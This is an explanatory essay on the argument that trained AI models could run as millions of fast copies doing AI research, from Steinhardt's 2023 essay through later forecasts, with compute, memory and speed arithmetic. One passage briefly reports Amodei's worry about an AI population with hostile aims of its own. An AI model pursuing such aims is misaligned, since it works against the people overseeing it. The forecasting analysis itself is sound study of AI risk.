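# Fast, Numerous AI Copies: How a 2023 Argument Was Reused in Scenarios of a Datacenter Full of AI Researchers

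## The 2023 argument and the scenarios that reused it

Several of the best-known forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on the same argument. A company that trained an AI system able to do a researcher's job could run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of it at once, and each copy might work faster than a person. If the company set the copies to work on AI research, AI might improve much faster than it does with human researchers alone. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worked through this reasoning in June 2023, in an essay about a hypothetical language model of the year 2030. Versions of the argument have since appeared in other essays, a month-by-month scenario and a report from a leading AI laboratory.

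### Tokens, training and copies

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. It stores what it has learned in its weights, a very long list of numbers. To train the model, engineers run a vast body of text through it and adjust the weights a little after each batch so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Later they adjust the weights further by rewarding good answers. Forecasters measure the total computation used for training in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

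Inference means running a trained model. Each new token requires one pass through the model, and *Counting AGIs*, a November 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a pass takes roughly two FLOP per weight. This is far less compute than training takes, which for a leading model commonly uses a large cluster of chips for about 100 days.

A trained model is therefore a file, and anyone who holds the file can load it onto more chips. The result is a copy: one running instance of the model, working on its own task, with the same weights as every other instance. A second human researcher needs two decades of schooling, just as the first did, whereas a second copy needs only chips. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, add that a program's memory can go along with its code. A new copy can then start out with the accumulated experience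 of an old one, and its operators can pause it and resume it at will. (In practice a group of chips usually loads the weights once and serves many tasks side by side, so a count of copies is really a count of tasks under way.)

In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, from the same month as Steinhardt's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman drew the same contrast between software, which can be copied freely, and hardware, which is limited by how much someone has spent on it. The number of copies a company could run therefore depends on how many chips it already has, and a company that has just trained a large model has many.

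Tom Davidson, who was then studying the pace of AI progress at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave an informal version of this argument in 80,000 Hours' *How quickly AI could transform the world*, a podcast interview from the month before the essay. He said that a model trains on millions of days of experience, so it is fairly obvious that its makers can run millions of copies. This doesn't quite follow, because a million days of experience spread over a 100-day training run corresponds to only about 10,000 copies working at once. Running millions at once would require hundreds of millions of days of training data, or more chips. But the argument is broadly right, and it gets stronger as training runs take in more data.

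### Steinhardt's chain of premises

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had come out in March 2023 and surprised many people. Steinhardt thought they were forecasting badly because they took the best current system and added whatever improvements felt reasonable, which produces guesses that are too low in a fast-moving field. He preferred to measure how quickly training computation, data supply, scores on standard tests and the speed at which models produce text had been increasing, then extend those trends, allowing for slowdowns and speed-ups. He used this method to sketch "GPT2030", the sort of large model one should expect in 2030 if the trends held.

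The part of the sketch that concerns copies has four steps.

1. Whoever trains a model owns enough chips to run many copies of it. Training already involves running the model many times in parallel, and the chips are still there when training ends. Steinhardt estimated that the computation spent on training GPT2030 would buy 1.8 million years of work at human speed, enough for more than a million copies side by side.

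2. Each copy thinks faster than a person. His central figure was five times as fast, counted in words per minute.

3. Copies multiplied by speed give a huge quantity of work. On his figures, the copies could get through the 1.8 million years in 2.4 months. Since they need no sleep, about 40 million people on ordinary working hours would have to labor for those 2.4 months to match them.

4. Work of the right kind speeds up research.

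The first of these is close to simple arithmetic, but the claim about speed is much more speculative. Steinhardt gave each figure a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile of what he expected. For speed, the range was from half to twenty times the human rate. He therefore saw a one-in-four chance that the copies would think at less than half human speed, and he suspected that even this range was too narrow. For the quantity of work, the range was 400,000 to 10 million years.

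The argument has the most conditions where it moves from work in general to research. Steinhardt expected the copies to matter where a task suits language models and needs only data that somebody can collect quickly. The task must also break down into parts that the model can do reliably, or come with an automatic check on the result. Mathematics fits because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can verify it. He thought GPT2030 could produce ten times the yearly output of human mathematicians every few days. He was more cautious about machine learning, where he expected the model to run experiments and write them up while graduate students and research scientists gave direction and judged the results. He also guessed that a copy would manage only several days' worth of human work before a person had to steer or reset it.

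Steinhardt also argued that copies can share what they learn. Because they all have the same weights, engineers can write what one copy has learned into the weights of all. He estimated that a million copies could take in 2,500 human years of learning in a day, and he credited the argument to Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, from whom he first heard it.

Steinhardt's forecast extends trends that human researchers had produced and does not account for how the AI copies would change them. A reader who replied to the essay pointed out that if a 2030 model would greatly accelerate AI research, a 2027 model would already accelerate it substantially, and the abilities Steinhardt expected for 2030 would arrive sooner. The writers who came next were most interested in this feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research.

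### The later texts, 2024 to 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, before he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, in June 2024. The chapter "From AGI to Superintelligence" opens with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 prediction of an "intelligence explosion" once machines can design better machines. In it, Aschenbrenner argues that progress would continue past artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any intellectual work a human professional can do. He expects a company to have perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, a unit that measures the quantity of output but not its quality. He argues that if they worked on AI research, they could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He uses these figures to show that such a speedup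 is plausible, and says the exact numbers do not matter much beyond that.

Four months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what could go right. It covers biology, neuroscience, economic development, peace, and work and meaning. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recalls that he had wanted to give people something inspiring to fight for. The earlier essay defined "powerful AI" by a list of properties, which he summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". One property is that the resources used in training can run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Copies and speed are therefore part of the definition, and Amodei gives brief grounds for both: the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027 and how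 fast the models of 2024 read and wrote a page. The essay is mainly about what would follow if such a system existed.

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as it automates its own research. They aimed to predict accurately and to be concrete enough that people could later check who had been right. In March 2027 of the story, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3. By September it runs 300,000 copies of the successor, at about 50 times human thinking speed. These figures come from one worked example, and the team thought events might plausibly run up to about five times faster or slower. In November 2025 they added a note that, at publication, 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and their median dates were somewhat later.

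Amodei's January 2026 essay is a companion piece on the dangers of AI, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called it a sequel to his 2024 essay. Amodei repeats the earlier definition in full, then asks what a national security adviser should fear if a country of 50 million such geniuses appeared around 2027. His answers range from an AI population with hostile aims of its own to mass unemployment. He also reports that the feedback loop has begun at Anthropic, where AI writes much of the code (90% of the programming behind its products, according to Axios). He thinks a generation of AI that builds the next one by itself might be only one or two years away.

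Google DeepMind's report followed in June 2026. Genewein and colleagues assume that human-level AGI already exists, the point the other writers hope or fear to reach, and ask how AI might go on to outperform whole organizations of human experts. They describe four routes, including a large collective of AI copies and AI that improves itself, and the frictions that could slow each one. They make no firm prediction about which route AI will take. They estimate the number of copies from growth rates. If computing power and efficiency together keep growing tenfold a year, then in ten years ten billion instances could run for each one that can run today. They have since revised the report, which now cites OpenAI's 2026 proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. Steinhardt had expected the copies to matter most readily in mathematics.

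### Who drew on whom

A later text may share this reasoning with Steinhardt's essay because it drew on the essay or because both drew on earlier work. The multiplication is also simple enough that two people looking at the same chips could have done it independently.

The evidence that a later author had read Steinhardt is strongest for Aschenbrenner. Steinhardt thanks him for feedback on drafts of the essay, so Aschenbrenner knew the argument a year before he published his own version. *Situational Awareness* also starts from the same speed, about five times the human rate, and includes a tradeoff that Steinhardt had worked out, running fewer copies to make each one faster. Other inputs differ. For example, Aschenbrenner assumed that people think at 100 tokens a minute, a fifth of Steinhardt's figure. The acknowledgment does not show who originated the shared ideas, since Aschenbrenner may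 have contributed some to the essay through his feedback as well as taken some from it.

Steinhardt thanks Davidson in the same list. After publication, Davidson found an arithmetic error in the passage on trading copies for speed, and another reader passed the correction on.

*AI 2027* borrows a phrase from Amodei but not his numbers. In June 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain now has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with Amodei's phrase in quotation marks, but this country has a few hundred thousand inhabitants, compared with millions in Amodei's. The DeepMind report, by Genewein and colleagues, cites both Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* as forecasts that extend the trends of the past decade. It also cites Aschenbrenner for "effective compute", a measure that combines more hardware with better algorithms.

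Steinhardt cites three earlier estimates of similar quantities, all from Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI and then to run one. In 2022, a year before Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky used the report's framework to estimate how large a workforce the training hardware could run. He concluded in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that whoever created the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He noted that this was over a thousand times the number of people who work at Intel or Google.

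Davidson's 2023 report then turned the idea into a model of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far exceeding them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Clearly superhuman systems would follow within another year. Davidson's model includes the feedback loop that Steinhardt's reader found missing from the essay, and the reader referred Steinhardt to that model.

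Steinhardt knew his numbers were lower than his predecessors'. He attributed the difference from Cotra and Davidson mainly to how he treated the coming shortage of human-written text. Karnofsky's figure, which Steinhardt quotes as 100 million copies, assumed a training run a hundred times larger than Steinhardt's, and even for a run of that size Steinhardt would have estimated closer to 18 million. His main contribution was to calibrate the existing argument by tying it to measured trends and the observed speed of real models, and by setting a date.

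Davidson also estimated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, a figure people sometimes repeat without naming him. *Counting AGIs* quotes it from the Future of Life Institute's interview *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (September 8, 2023). In the quotation, each copy produces ten words a second, and Davidson expects the number of copies to rise to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. He had also written out the calculation for the blog Planned Obsolescence, using a rate of ten tokens a second, which is about a quarter slower. He had given 80,000 Hours a looser guess of "maybe a million", warning that he had not crunched the numbers and that the true figure might be a bit lower.

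Davidson's influence on the 2027 scenario is easier to trace than Steinhardt's, though only through one connection. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote *AI 2027* with four others. His job was to make the text readable, so the connection shows only that one member of the team knew Davidson's work well. A chart in the scenario sets human thinking speed at ten words a second, the same rate that Davidson gave his copies of GPT-4, but such a round number could have come from elsewhere. One of the team had also published his own forecasting scenario in August 2021, almost two years before Steinhardt's essay.

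The only evidence that Amodei borrowed from Steinhardt is the similarity between their arguments. Amodei's sentence about reusing the training resources to run millions of instances could summarize Steinhardt's first premise, but it could equally summarize Karnofsky's or Davidson's argument, and the head of an AI company would know the reasons he gives anyway. Steinhardt was also not the obvious source. In November 2024, *Counting AGIs* reviewed existing estimates of how many AGIs there would be at the start and found three, by Davidson, Aschenbrenner and Amodei, and none by Steinhardt.

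## How many copies: from training compute to a workforce

Steinhardt's count of copies starts from what he called the training overhang, the amount of work a model could do with the computation used to train it. He first calculated it for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and generating each token takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, or two for each of the model's 175 billion weights. The computation used to train GPT-3 could therefore have generated about 900 billion tokens.

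To turn tokens into labor, Steinhardt needed a human thinking rate, an assumption about how many tokens a minute a person thinks. He used 500. At that rate 900 billion tokens take 1.8 billion minutes, or about 3,400 years. (These are years of thinking around the clock, so each contains more than four times as many hours as an ordinary working year.)

A shortcut gives the same number and shows more clearly what it depends on. In training, each token of text requires a forward pass through the model and a backward pass to calculate how to adjust the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so training on a token takes about as much compute as generating three. The overhang is therefore about three times the number of tokens in the training data, which for GPT-3 was 300 billion. Model size cancels out because it increases the compute needed for training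 and for running the model in the same proportion, so forecasting the training overhang amounts to forecasting how much data future models will train on.

### From GPT-3 to 2030

Steinhardt expected the largest training run of 2030 to use 10²⁸ FLOP, about 33,000 times as much as GPT-3's training. He got this figure by taking the geometric average of two forecasts: 4.7 × 10²⁸ from Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), who extrapolated from more than 500 existing models, and 2.3 × 10²⁷ from the forecasting site Metaculus.

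The overhang grows much more slowly than this. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for getting the best model out of a given training budget, a developer with a hundred times the budget should use ten times as many weights and ten times as much data. The overhang is proportional to the amount of data, so it grows with the square root of the budget. Here it grows by a factor of about 180, from GPT-3's 3,400 human-years to about 620,000.

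Steinhardt then multiplied by four, to get 2.5 million human-years, because GPT-3 was about four times too large for its training compute. OpenAI had trained it before anyone knew the Chinchilla rule. A model of the right size would need a quarter as much computation per token, so the same computation would produce four times as many tokens.

That figure assumes developers can find all the data the rule calls for, which Steinhardt doubted. Villalobos and colleagues (2022) had estimated that high-quality text would run out by 2026. If developers could use nothing else, their datasets would grow only eightfold by 2030, and so would the overhang. Alternatively, developers might have models write new training text, as Huang and colleagues (2022) had done by generating 32 chains of reasoning for each question and keeping some of them. If five in 32 were worth keeping, as Steinhardt supposed, each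 token used in training would take as much compute as 8.4 forward passes, up from three, and the overhang would grow 300-fold. His own guess was between 12-fold and 200-fold, with a central estimate of 100-fold, and from this he derived the 1.8 million human-years he reported.

His stated factors multiply to 1.36 million (3,400 × 4 × 100), and reaching 1.8 million would take growth of about 130-fold instead of 100-fold. The gap is small compared with his uncertainty, since the middle half of his distribution runs from 0.4 to 10 million. 1.8 million human-years corresponds to training on roughly 160 trillion tokens, about 500 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

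### A stock of work and a flow of work

The 1.8 million human-years are a total amount of work, which the copies could do quickly or slowly. To convert that total into a workforce, measured in work per day, you have to know how many chips are available or, equivalently, how long those chips took to train the model.

Steinhardt converts training compute into a number of copies in his discussion of how copies learn. Citing Sevilla and colleagues (2022), he assumes that training lasts no more than 1.2 years. Chips that can do 1.8 million human-years of work in 1.2 years can run 1.5 million copies at human speed.

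Elsewhere in the essay he leaves this step out and says that copies running at five times human speed would get through the 1.8 million years in 2.4 months, which is a year divided by five. But making each copy faster doesn't create more computation. The chips produce a limited number of tokens per second across all the copies, so if each copy runs five times as fast, at most a fifth as many can run. On the chips that trained the model, the work therefore takes as long as the training did, 1.2 years, however fast each copy runs. Finishing in 2.4 months would take 1.8 million copies at five times human speed, equal to nine million at human speed. The company would need six times as many chips, enough to repeat the entire training run in 2.4 months.

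This changes the size of the workforce. Nine million copies thinking around the clock match the 40 million people mentioned earlier, who work ordinary hours, but 1.5 million copies match only six or seven million people.

The 1.2 years was an upper limit, though. Leading models have commonly trained for about 100 days, and chips that could train GPT2030 in that time could also do 1.8 million human-years of work in the same 100 days, or 3.3 months. Steinhardt's 2.4 months is therefore fairly close to the figure for a fast training run. The shorter time comes from using more chips, not from running each copy faster.

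Readers of the essay don't seem to have noticed the problem with the 2.4-month figure. A follow-up post that compared the 1.8 million years with the working time of various professions took the figure as given, and so did a commenter who thought longer working hours might cut that to one month. Davidson came closest when he found an error in the neighboring claim that 360,000 copies, sped up further, could each do a year's work in three days. He objected that this would amount to getting computation for free. The same objection applies to the 2.4 months if the company has only the chips it trained on.

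Steinhardt also counted copies in a second way, which doesn't depend on training. A company that serves a million users at any given moment must have the chips to run a million copies. He estimated that ChatGPT's 13 million daily users in January 2023 requested about 50,000 person-days of text a day, and thought a twentyfold increase was fairly plausible. Google alone has since far exceeded that. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, reports that Google says it processes 1.2 billion tokens a second, of which perhaps 130 million are output. At 500 tokens a minute per person, that output equals the thinking of about 16 million people working without a break. Much of it is presumably short summaries of search results, and this measure doesn't capture how valuable the work is.

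### From the training cluster to the whole fleet

Amodei keeps Steinhardt's premise almost unchanged, with "millions of instances" running on the resources that trained the model. He avoids the problem with the 2.4 months because he counts copies running at the same time. He cites the projected size of clusters in 2027 but gives no training budget, training time or human thinking rate, so anyone checking the claim has to supply them.

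*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the *AI 2027* supplement on computing power, projects a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP from April 2026 to March 2027, producing a model with about ten trillion weights. The same amount of computation could generate 10¹⁵ tokens from that model, or 3.8 million human-years of thought at Steinhardt's 500 tokens a minute. Since the run takes about a year, its chips could support nearly four million copies at human speed. That fits Amodei's "millions of instances", but he also describes each one as running at 10 to 100 times human speed, and even at ten times, the chips could run fewer than 400,000. The estimate comes closer to his description if people think more slowly than Steinhardt assumed. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, the same chips could run nearly two million copies at ten times human speed, roughly the bottom of Amodei's range.

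The 50 million geniuses in Amodei's 2026 essay are a supposition and don't come out of any such calculation.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner drops the training run as a starting point and counts every chip the company would have. He expected that by 2027 the largest training clusters would contain more than ten million A100-equivalents (the A100 is an older Nvidia chip with about a third of the H100's computing power). The fleets that serve customers would be larger still. To work out how many tokens such a fleet could produce, he used prices:

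- GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, cost three cents per thousand tokens, so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens.
- An hour on an A100 cost about a dollar. If the price of tokens reflects the cost of chips, each chip produces 33,000 tokens an hour.
- A fleet in the tens of millions then produces about a trillion tokens an hour. (The trillion implies 30 million chips.)
- A person who thinks 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour. Dividing a trillion by 6,000 gives 167 million human-equivalents, which Aschenbrenner rounds up to 200 million.
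- He sets aside half of the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million.

A trillion tokens an hour is 24 trillion a day. A public archive of the web holds about 30 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, which is why he said the fleet could write an entire internet every day.

An advantage of using token prices instead of FLOP is that the estimate should err on the low side, because the price already covers the seller's profit and whatever keeps chips from working at full capacity. The weak point is that Aschenbrenner applies a 2024 price to the much larger models of 2027. He had some grounds for this, since GPT-4 cost less in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release, despite being far more capable. He also argued from the Chinchilla rule, by which a model's size grows with the square root of effective compute. He thought better algorithms were responsible for about half of the growth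 in effective compute (measured in factors of ten), so if they also made models cheaper to run, the savings would cancel out the extra size. He admits that improvements in training don't always make models cheaper to run.

Later measurements suggest that Aschenbrenner's estimate was, if anything, cautious. Epoch AI estimated that all of the world's large Nvidia Blackwell systems could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 if they had run Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model with a trillion weights. The rate depends on how much text the model has to read for each request. Aschenbrenner's figure of a trillion tokens an hour is about 280 million a second, from a fleet with similar computing power. A model that needed several times as much computing power per token as Kimi K2.6 would still reach his figure, except on the longest requests.

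### Chip supply, a 6% share and the memory limit

*AI 2027* begins with the supply of chips. Dean measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power. He estimated that the world had about ten million in March 2025 and would have 100 million by the end of 2027. In his model, better designs make a given area of chip 1.35 times as powerful each year, and manufacturers produce 1.65 times as much chip area. The main constraints on production are the supply of fast memory and the delicate work of joining it to the processors. Production lines for the processors themselves are not a constraint, since AI chips took up at most 3% of the relevant lines at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2023.

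Dean then expected the leading company's share of the world's capacity to rise from around 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% by late 2027, when it would be using about 15 million H100-equivalents. Only 6% of these, or roughly a million, would run AI researchers. Another 35% would go to experiments, 22% to generating synthetic training data, 20% to training runs and 13% to serving paying customers, with a little left for monitoring. Dean kept the AI researchers' share small because he thought a company with so much AI labor would run short of chips for experiments before it ran short of researchers.

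If Dean had given the AI researchers half of the chips, as Aschenbrenner did, he could have had eight times as many researchers. The division of chips within the company is among his least certain inputs. He calls it a best guess, whereas he describes his forecasts of chip production and of who will use the chips as uncertain but informed.

He also converts chips to copies differently from Steinhardt. The training overhang accounts only for arithmetic, but a chip running a language model spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory. For every new token, it has to read all of the weights and a record of the text so far, called the key-value cache. Copies running side by side can share one reading of the weights, but each needs its own cache, which grows with the length of the text. Memory capacity therefore limits how many copies fit on a chip, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which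 the chip can read its memory, limits how fast they run.

Dean illustrates this with a chip that he expected the leading company to design for itself by 2027. It has the computing power of 100 H100s and 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with ten trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up five terabytes. Dean sets aside 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for caches. If each copy has an average of 20,000 tokens in context, he calculates that 440 copies fit on a chip, so 1,000 chips can run 440,000. To produce one token for each of its copies, a chip has to read the weights and all the caches, which total 16 terabytes. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each copy can produce 45 tokens a second.

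To fit 440 copies on a chip, Dean seems to assume, without saying so, that the model compresses its cache about tenfold. The dimensions he gives for the model imply about 250 billion stored values per copy. At one byte each, these would fill 250 gigabytes, leaving room for only 44 copies. The assumption is reasonable, since existing models already compress their caches heavily. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6 would need less than one gigabyte for 20,000 tokens, compared with 25 in Dean's example, although Kimi is also a tenth of the size of Dean's model.

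The speed looks more doubtful. Epoch fitted its estimates to 111 benchmark runs and found that chips achieved only about 30% of their stated bandwidth, partly because they lost time communicating with each other. At that rate, each of the 440,000 copies would generate about 14 tokens a second. Operators can recover some of the lost speed by having a small model draft several tokens ahead for the large one to check, which Epoch expects to raise throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

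How much text each copy works with at once matters even more. The top of Epoch's range, 20 billion tokens a second, is for requests in which the model reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000. If it reads 128,000 tokens to write the same 1,000, the rate for the world's Blackwell systems falls to 500 million a second, a fortieth as much. An AI researcher that works with a large body of code and a long history of past experiments is closer to the second case. A company might therefore be able to run far fewer copies on long projects than on short, self-contained tasks.

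The 440,000 copies per 1,000 chips is also a ceiling, and Dean doesn't expect the company to reach it. In early 2027 the company would have the equivalent of 4,000 such chips for its AI researchers, enough to run more than 1.7 million slow copies. He assumes it would prefer 300,000 faster ones, rising to 600,000 by the last quarter. The scenario uses smaller numbers than the supplement, with 200,000 copies in March and 300,000 in September, compared with 300,000 and 500,000 in the supplement. The supplement's summary gives a total of about a million at the end of the year. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the 6%.

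### The forecasts against the chips of 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI has since estimated how many AI chips exist and who uses them. It also counts in H100-equivalents, which its *AI Chip Sales* defines by a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second. Dean defines the unit slightly differently, and chips can perform below their specifications under either definition, so only large differences between the two sets of figures are meaningful.

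Most of the later estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026). The figure for OpenAI at the end of 2024 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026), and the figure for the largest training run comes from Epoch AI's summary of findings.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast or estimate, April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
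| World stock, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | 20 million sold, about 16 million in operation |
| Growth of the world stock | 2.25-fold a year | About 3-fold in 2025 |
| OpenAI's capacity, end of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | 460,000 | 386,000 |
| Leading company's share of the world stock, around the end of 2025 | 9% | 10–15% (OpenAI) |
| Growth of the leading company's capacity | 3.4-fold a year | About 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025 (OpenAI) |
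| Leading company's power capacity, end of 2027 | About 10 gigawatts | "Low double-digit" gigawatts (OpenAI's internal forecast) |
| Largest training run | 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025, 4 × 10²⁷ by February 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest known) |

Dean's forecast of the chip supply has held up well, though growth has been somewhat faster than he expected. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold over a year. If that applies to 2026 as a whole, total sales will have grown from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 50 million a year later, compared with the 40 million he forecast.

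It is less clear which company had the most computing power. Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic, and the ranges for the first two overlap almost entirely.

OpenAI's fleet also offers a check on Steinhardt's forecast. Dean puts an H100 at about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and assumes that training achieves 40% of this. On those figures, all of OpenAI's chips could have completed a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, the size Steinhardt expected in 2030, in about five and a half months. If the compute for such a run equals 1.8 million human-years of work, the same chips could support about four million copies of GPT2030 at human speed, provided that they run a model as efficiently as they train one. Steinhardt had expected a leading developer to have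 enough chips for 1.5 million. OpenAI used about half of its capacity for research and development in 2025, and that half would have been enough. So the hardware for a million copies arrived more than four years before 2030, the date in his forecast.

As far as outsiders can tell, training runs have fallen behind Dean's projection. The largest run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dean had expected twice that by May 2025 and eight times that by February 2026. But information on closed models has been scarce since early 2025, and a company could have done a larger run without announcing it. The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If it continued at that pace from Grok 4, it would reach 10²⁸ FLOP around the middle of 2027 and 2 × 10²⁸ towards the end of that year, whereas Dean projected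 2 × 10²⁸ for March 2027.

Smaller training runs needn't mean fewer copies, because companies use most of their chips for other things and could run copies on those too. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of its models. Steinhardt gave a different reason why the training overhang might understate the number of copies, which was that a company can buy more chips after training. He thought a determined company might run ten times as many.

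The gap is widest for older models, because fleets keep growing after a model's training ends. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, found that a single site could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. Steinhardt guessed that GPT-4's training overhang, the work it could do with the compute used to train it, was 130,000 human-years. If so, a site with enough compute for 20 runs a month could run about 31 million copies of GPT-4 at human speed. By comparison, Davidson estimated in 2023 that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run 300,000 copies, each at roughly human speed by Steinhardt's measure.

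Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer training runs. Longer runs add to the training overhang without adding chips, so the total work that copies could do with that computation grows faster than the number of copies a company can run at once. Estimating the size of the workforce directly from training computation therefore overstates how fast it is growing.

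Memory, which Dean treated as the limit on the number of copies, has been growing faster than computing power. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference capacity that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Estimates based on FLOP alone would have missed more than half of that increase.

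The 6% is harder to check, because Epoch's estimates divide a company's chips only between research and development and serving users. Dean expected the share used to run AI researchers to rise slowly, from 3% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 6% in 2027. It may be rising much faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Six more months at that rate would multiply it by 64. Such growth can't continue for long, but it could push the share past 6% if the share started near Dean's 4%.

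The number of copies may not keep growing at the recent rate after 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding chips faster than the world as a whole, so each year they take a larger share of the total. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their fleets every year while world capacity triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. From then on, their fleets could grow only about as fast as manufacturers make chips. For the fleets to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from about a trillion dollars. Epoch thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

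## How fast each copy thinks, and the trade between speed and copies

A company can use the same chips to run many slow copies or fewer fast ones, so a count of copies means little without their speed. Steinhardt and the later writers all give this speed as a multiple of human speed. A model's speed is easy to measure in tokens per second, but the writers have to guess how fast people think, and their guesses differ by a factor of eight.

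### How fast does a person think?

Steinhardt estimated how fast people think by starting from activities that psychologists have timed. People read about 300 words a minute, speak about 160, and can follow speech at two or three times that rate, or roughly 400. For thinking itself, he relied on Korba (2016), which found that inner speech comes in flashes of words at about 380 words a minute, or about 4,200 if the flashes are expanded into full sentences. Steinhardt chose 380 because most of his figures lay between 300 and 400. At four tokens to three words, that gives his 500 tokens a minute.

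Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to produce 2,500 tokens a minute. That is five times human speed if we use the smaller number for human thought, but less than half human speed if we use the larger one, 4,200 words a minute. One could argue for the larger number because language models mostly write in full sentences. But nobody actually forms those 4,200 words, and a model that learned to reason in clipped notes would need fewer tokens for the same thought. Steinhardt thought training could remove some of the models' wordiness, though he wasn't sure they could match the efficiency of clipped human thought. He also saw a bias that understates the models' speed, because they often write things that people produce slowly, such as code or arguments with references. And he suspected that two tokens per word might be more realistic than 1.33, which would raise the human rate to 760 tokens a minute.

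Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 tokens a minute for human thought is a rough order-of-magnitude estimate, and he invites readers to consider their own internal monologue. It comes to 75 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary talk. That seems too slow for inner speech, but it may be a fair average for useful thought over a working day. The ten words a second in *AI 2027* come to 600 a minute, about twice the speed of skilled reading.

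Amodei's "10 to 100 times human speed" could mean many things unless the human rate is specified. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which tries to make Anthropic's forecast more precise, reduces this part of his definition to many copies running "at pretty high speeds".

### The forecasts beside a measured speed

To forecast speed, Steinhardt began with the models of April 2023. Lev McKinney tested them for him by having them count upward from one and timing the output. GPT-4 produced 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly Steinhardt's figure for humans, and the smaller GPT-3.5 produced about three times as many. Future models could be slower because they would be larger. In Pythia, a family of open models, a tenfold increase in size cut the speed to about a quarter. But chips and software were improving, and customers wanted text at least as fast as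 they could read it. After more than ten hours with the data, Steinhardt was still very uncertain whether models would get faster or slower. He settled on a median of 5x human speed because he expected further speed to bring diminishing practical benefits.

Aschenbrenner also starts from 5x, but for a much slower model. He based the figure on GPT-4's speed at its release, about 500 tokens a minute, which is five times his estimate of the human rate but only equal to Steinhardt's. He expected automated researchers to reach 10x soon after they arrived and 100x not long after that, mainly by finding more efficient algorithms. As a precedent, he cited Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which came a year after the original GPT-4, ran about ten times as fast and did about as well on reasoning tests.

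In the 2027 scenario, copies run at 30 times human speed in March and 50 times in September. Dean's supplement on computing power gives lower speeds of 230 tokens a second for the first quarter of 2027 and 430 for the last, which are 17 and 32 times the scenario's human rate. Yet in his summary, he projects a million copies running at 50 times human speed by the end of the year. The 600,000 copies in his detailed table would produce less than 40% as many tokens as those million copies.

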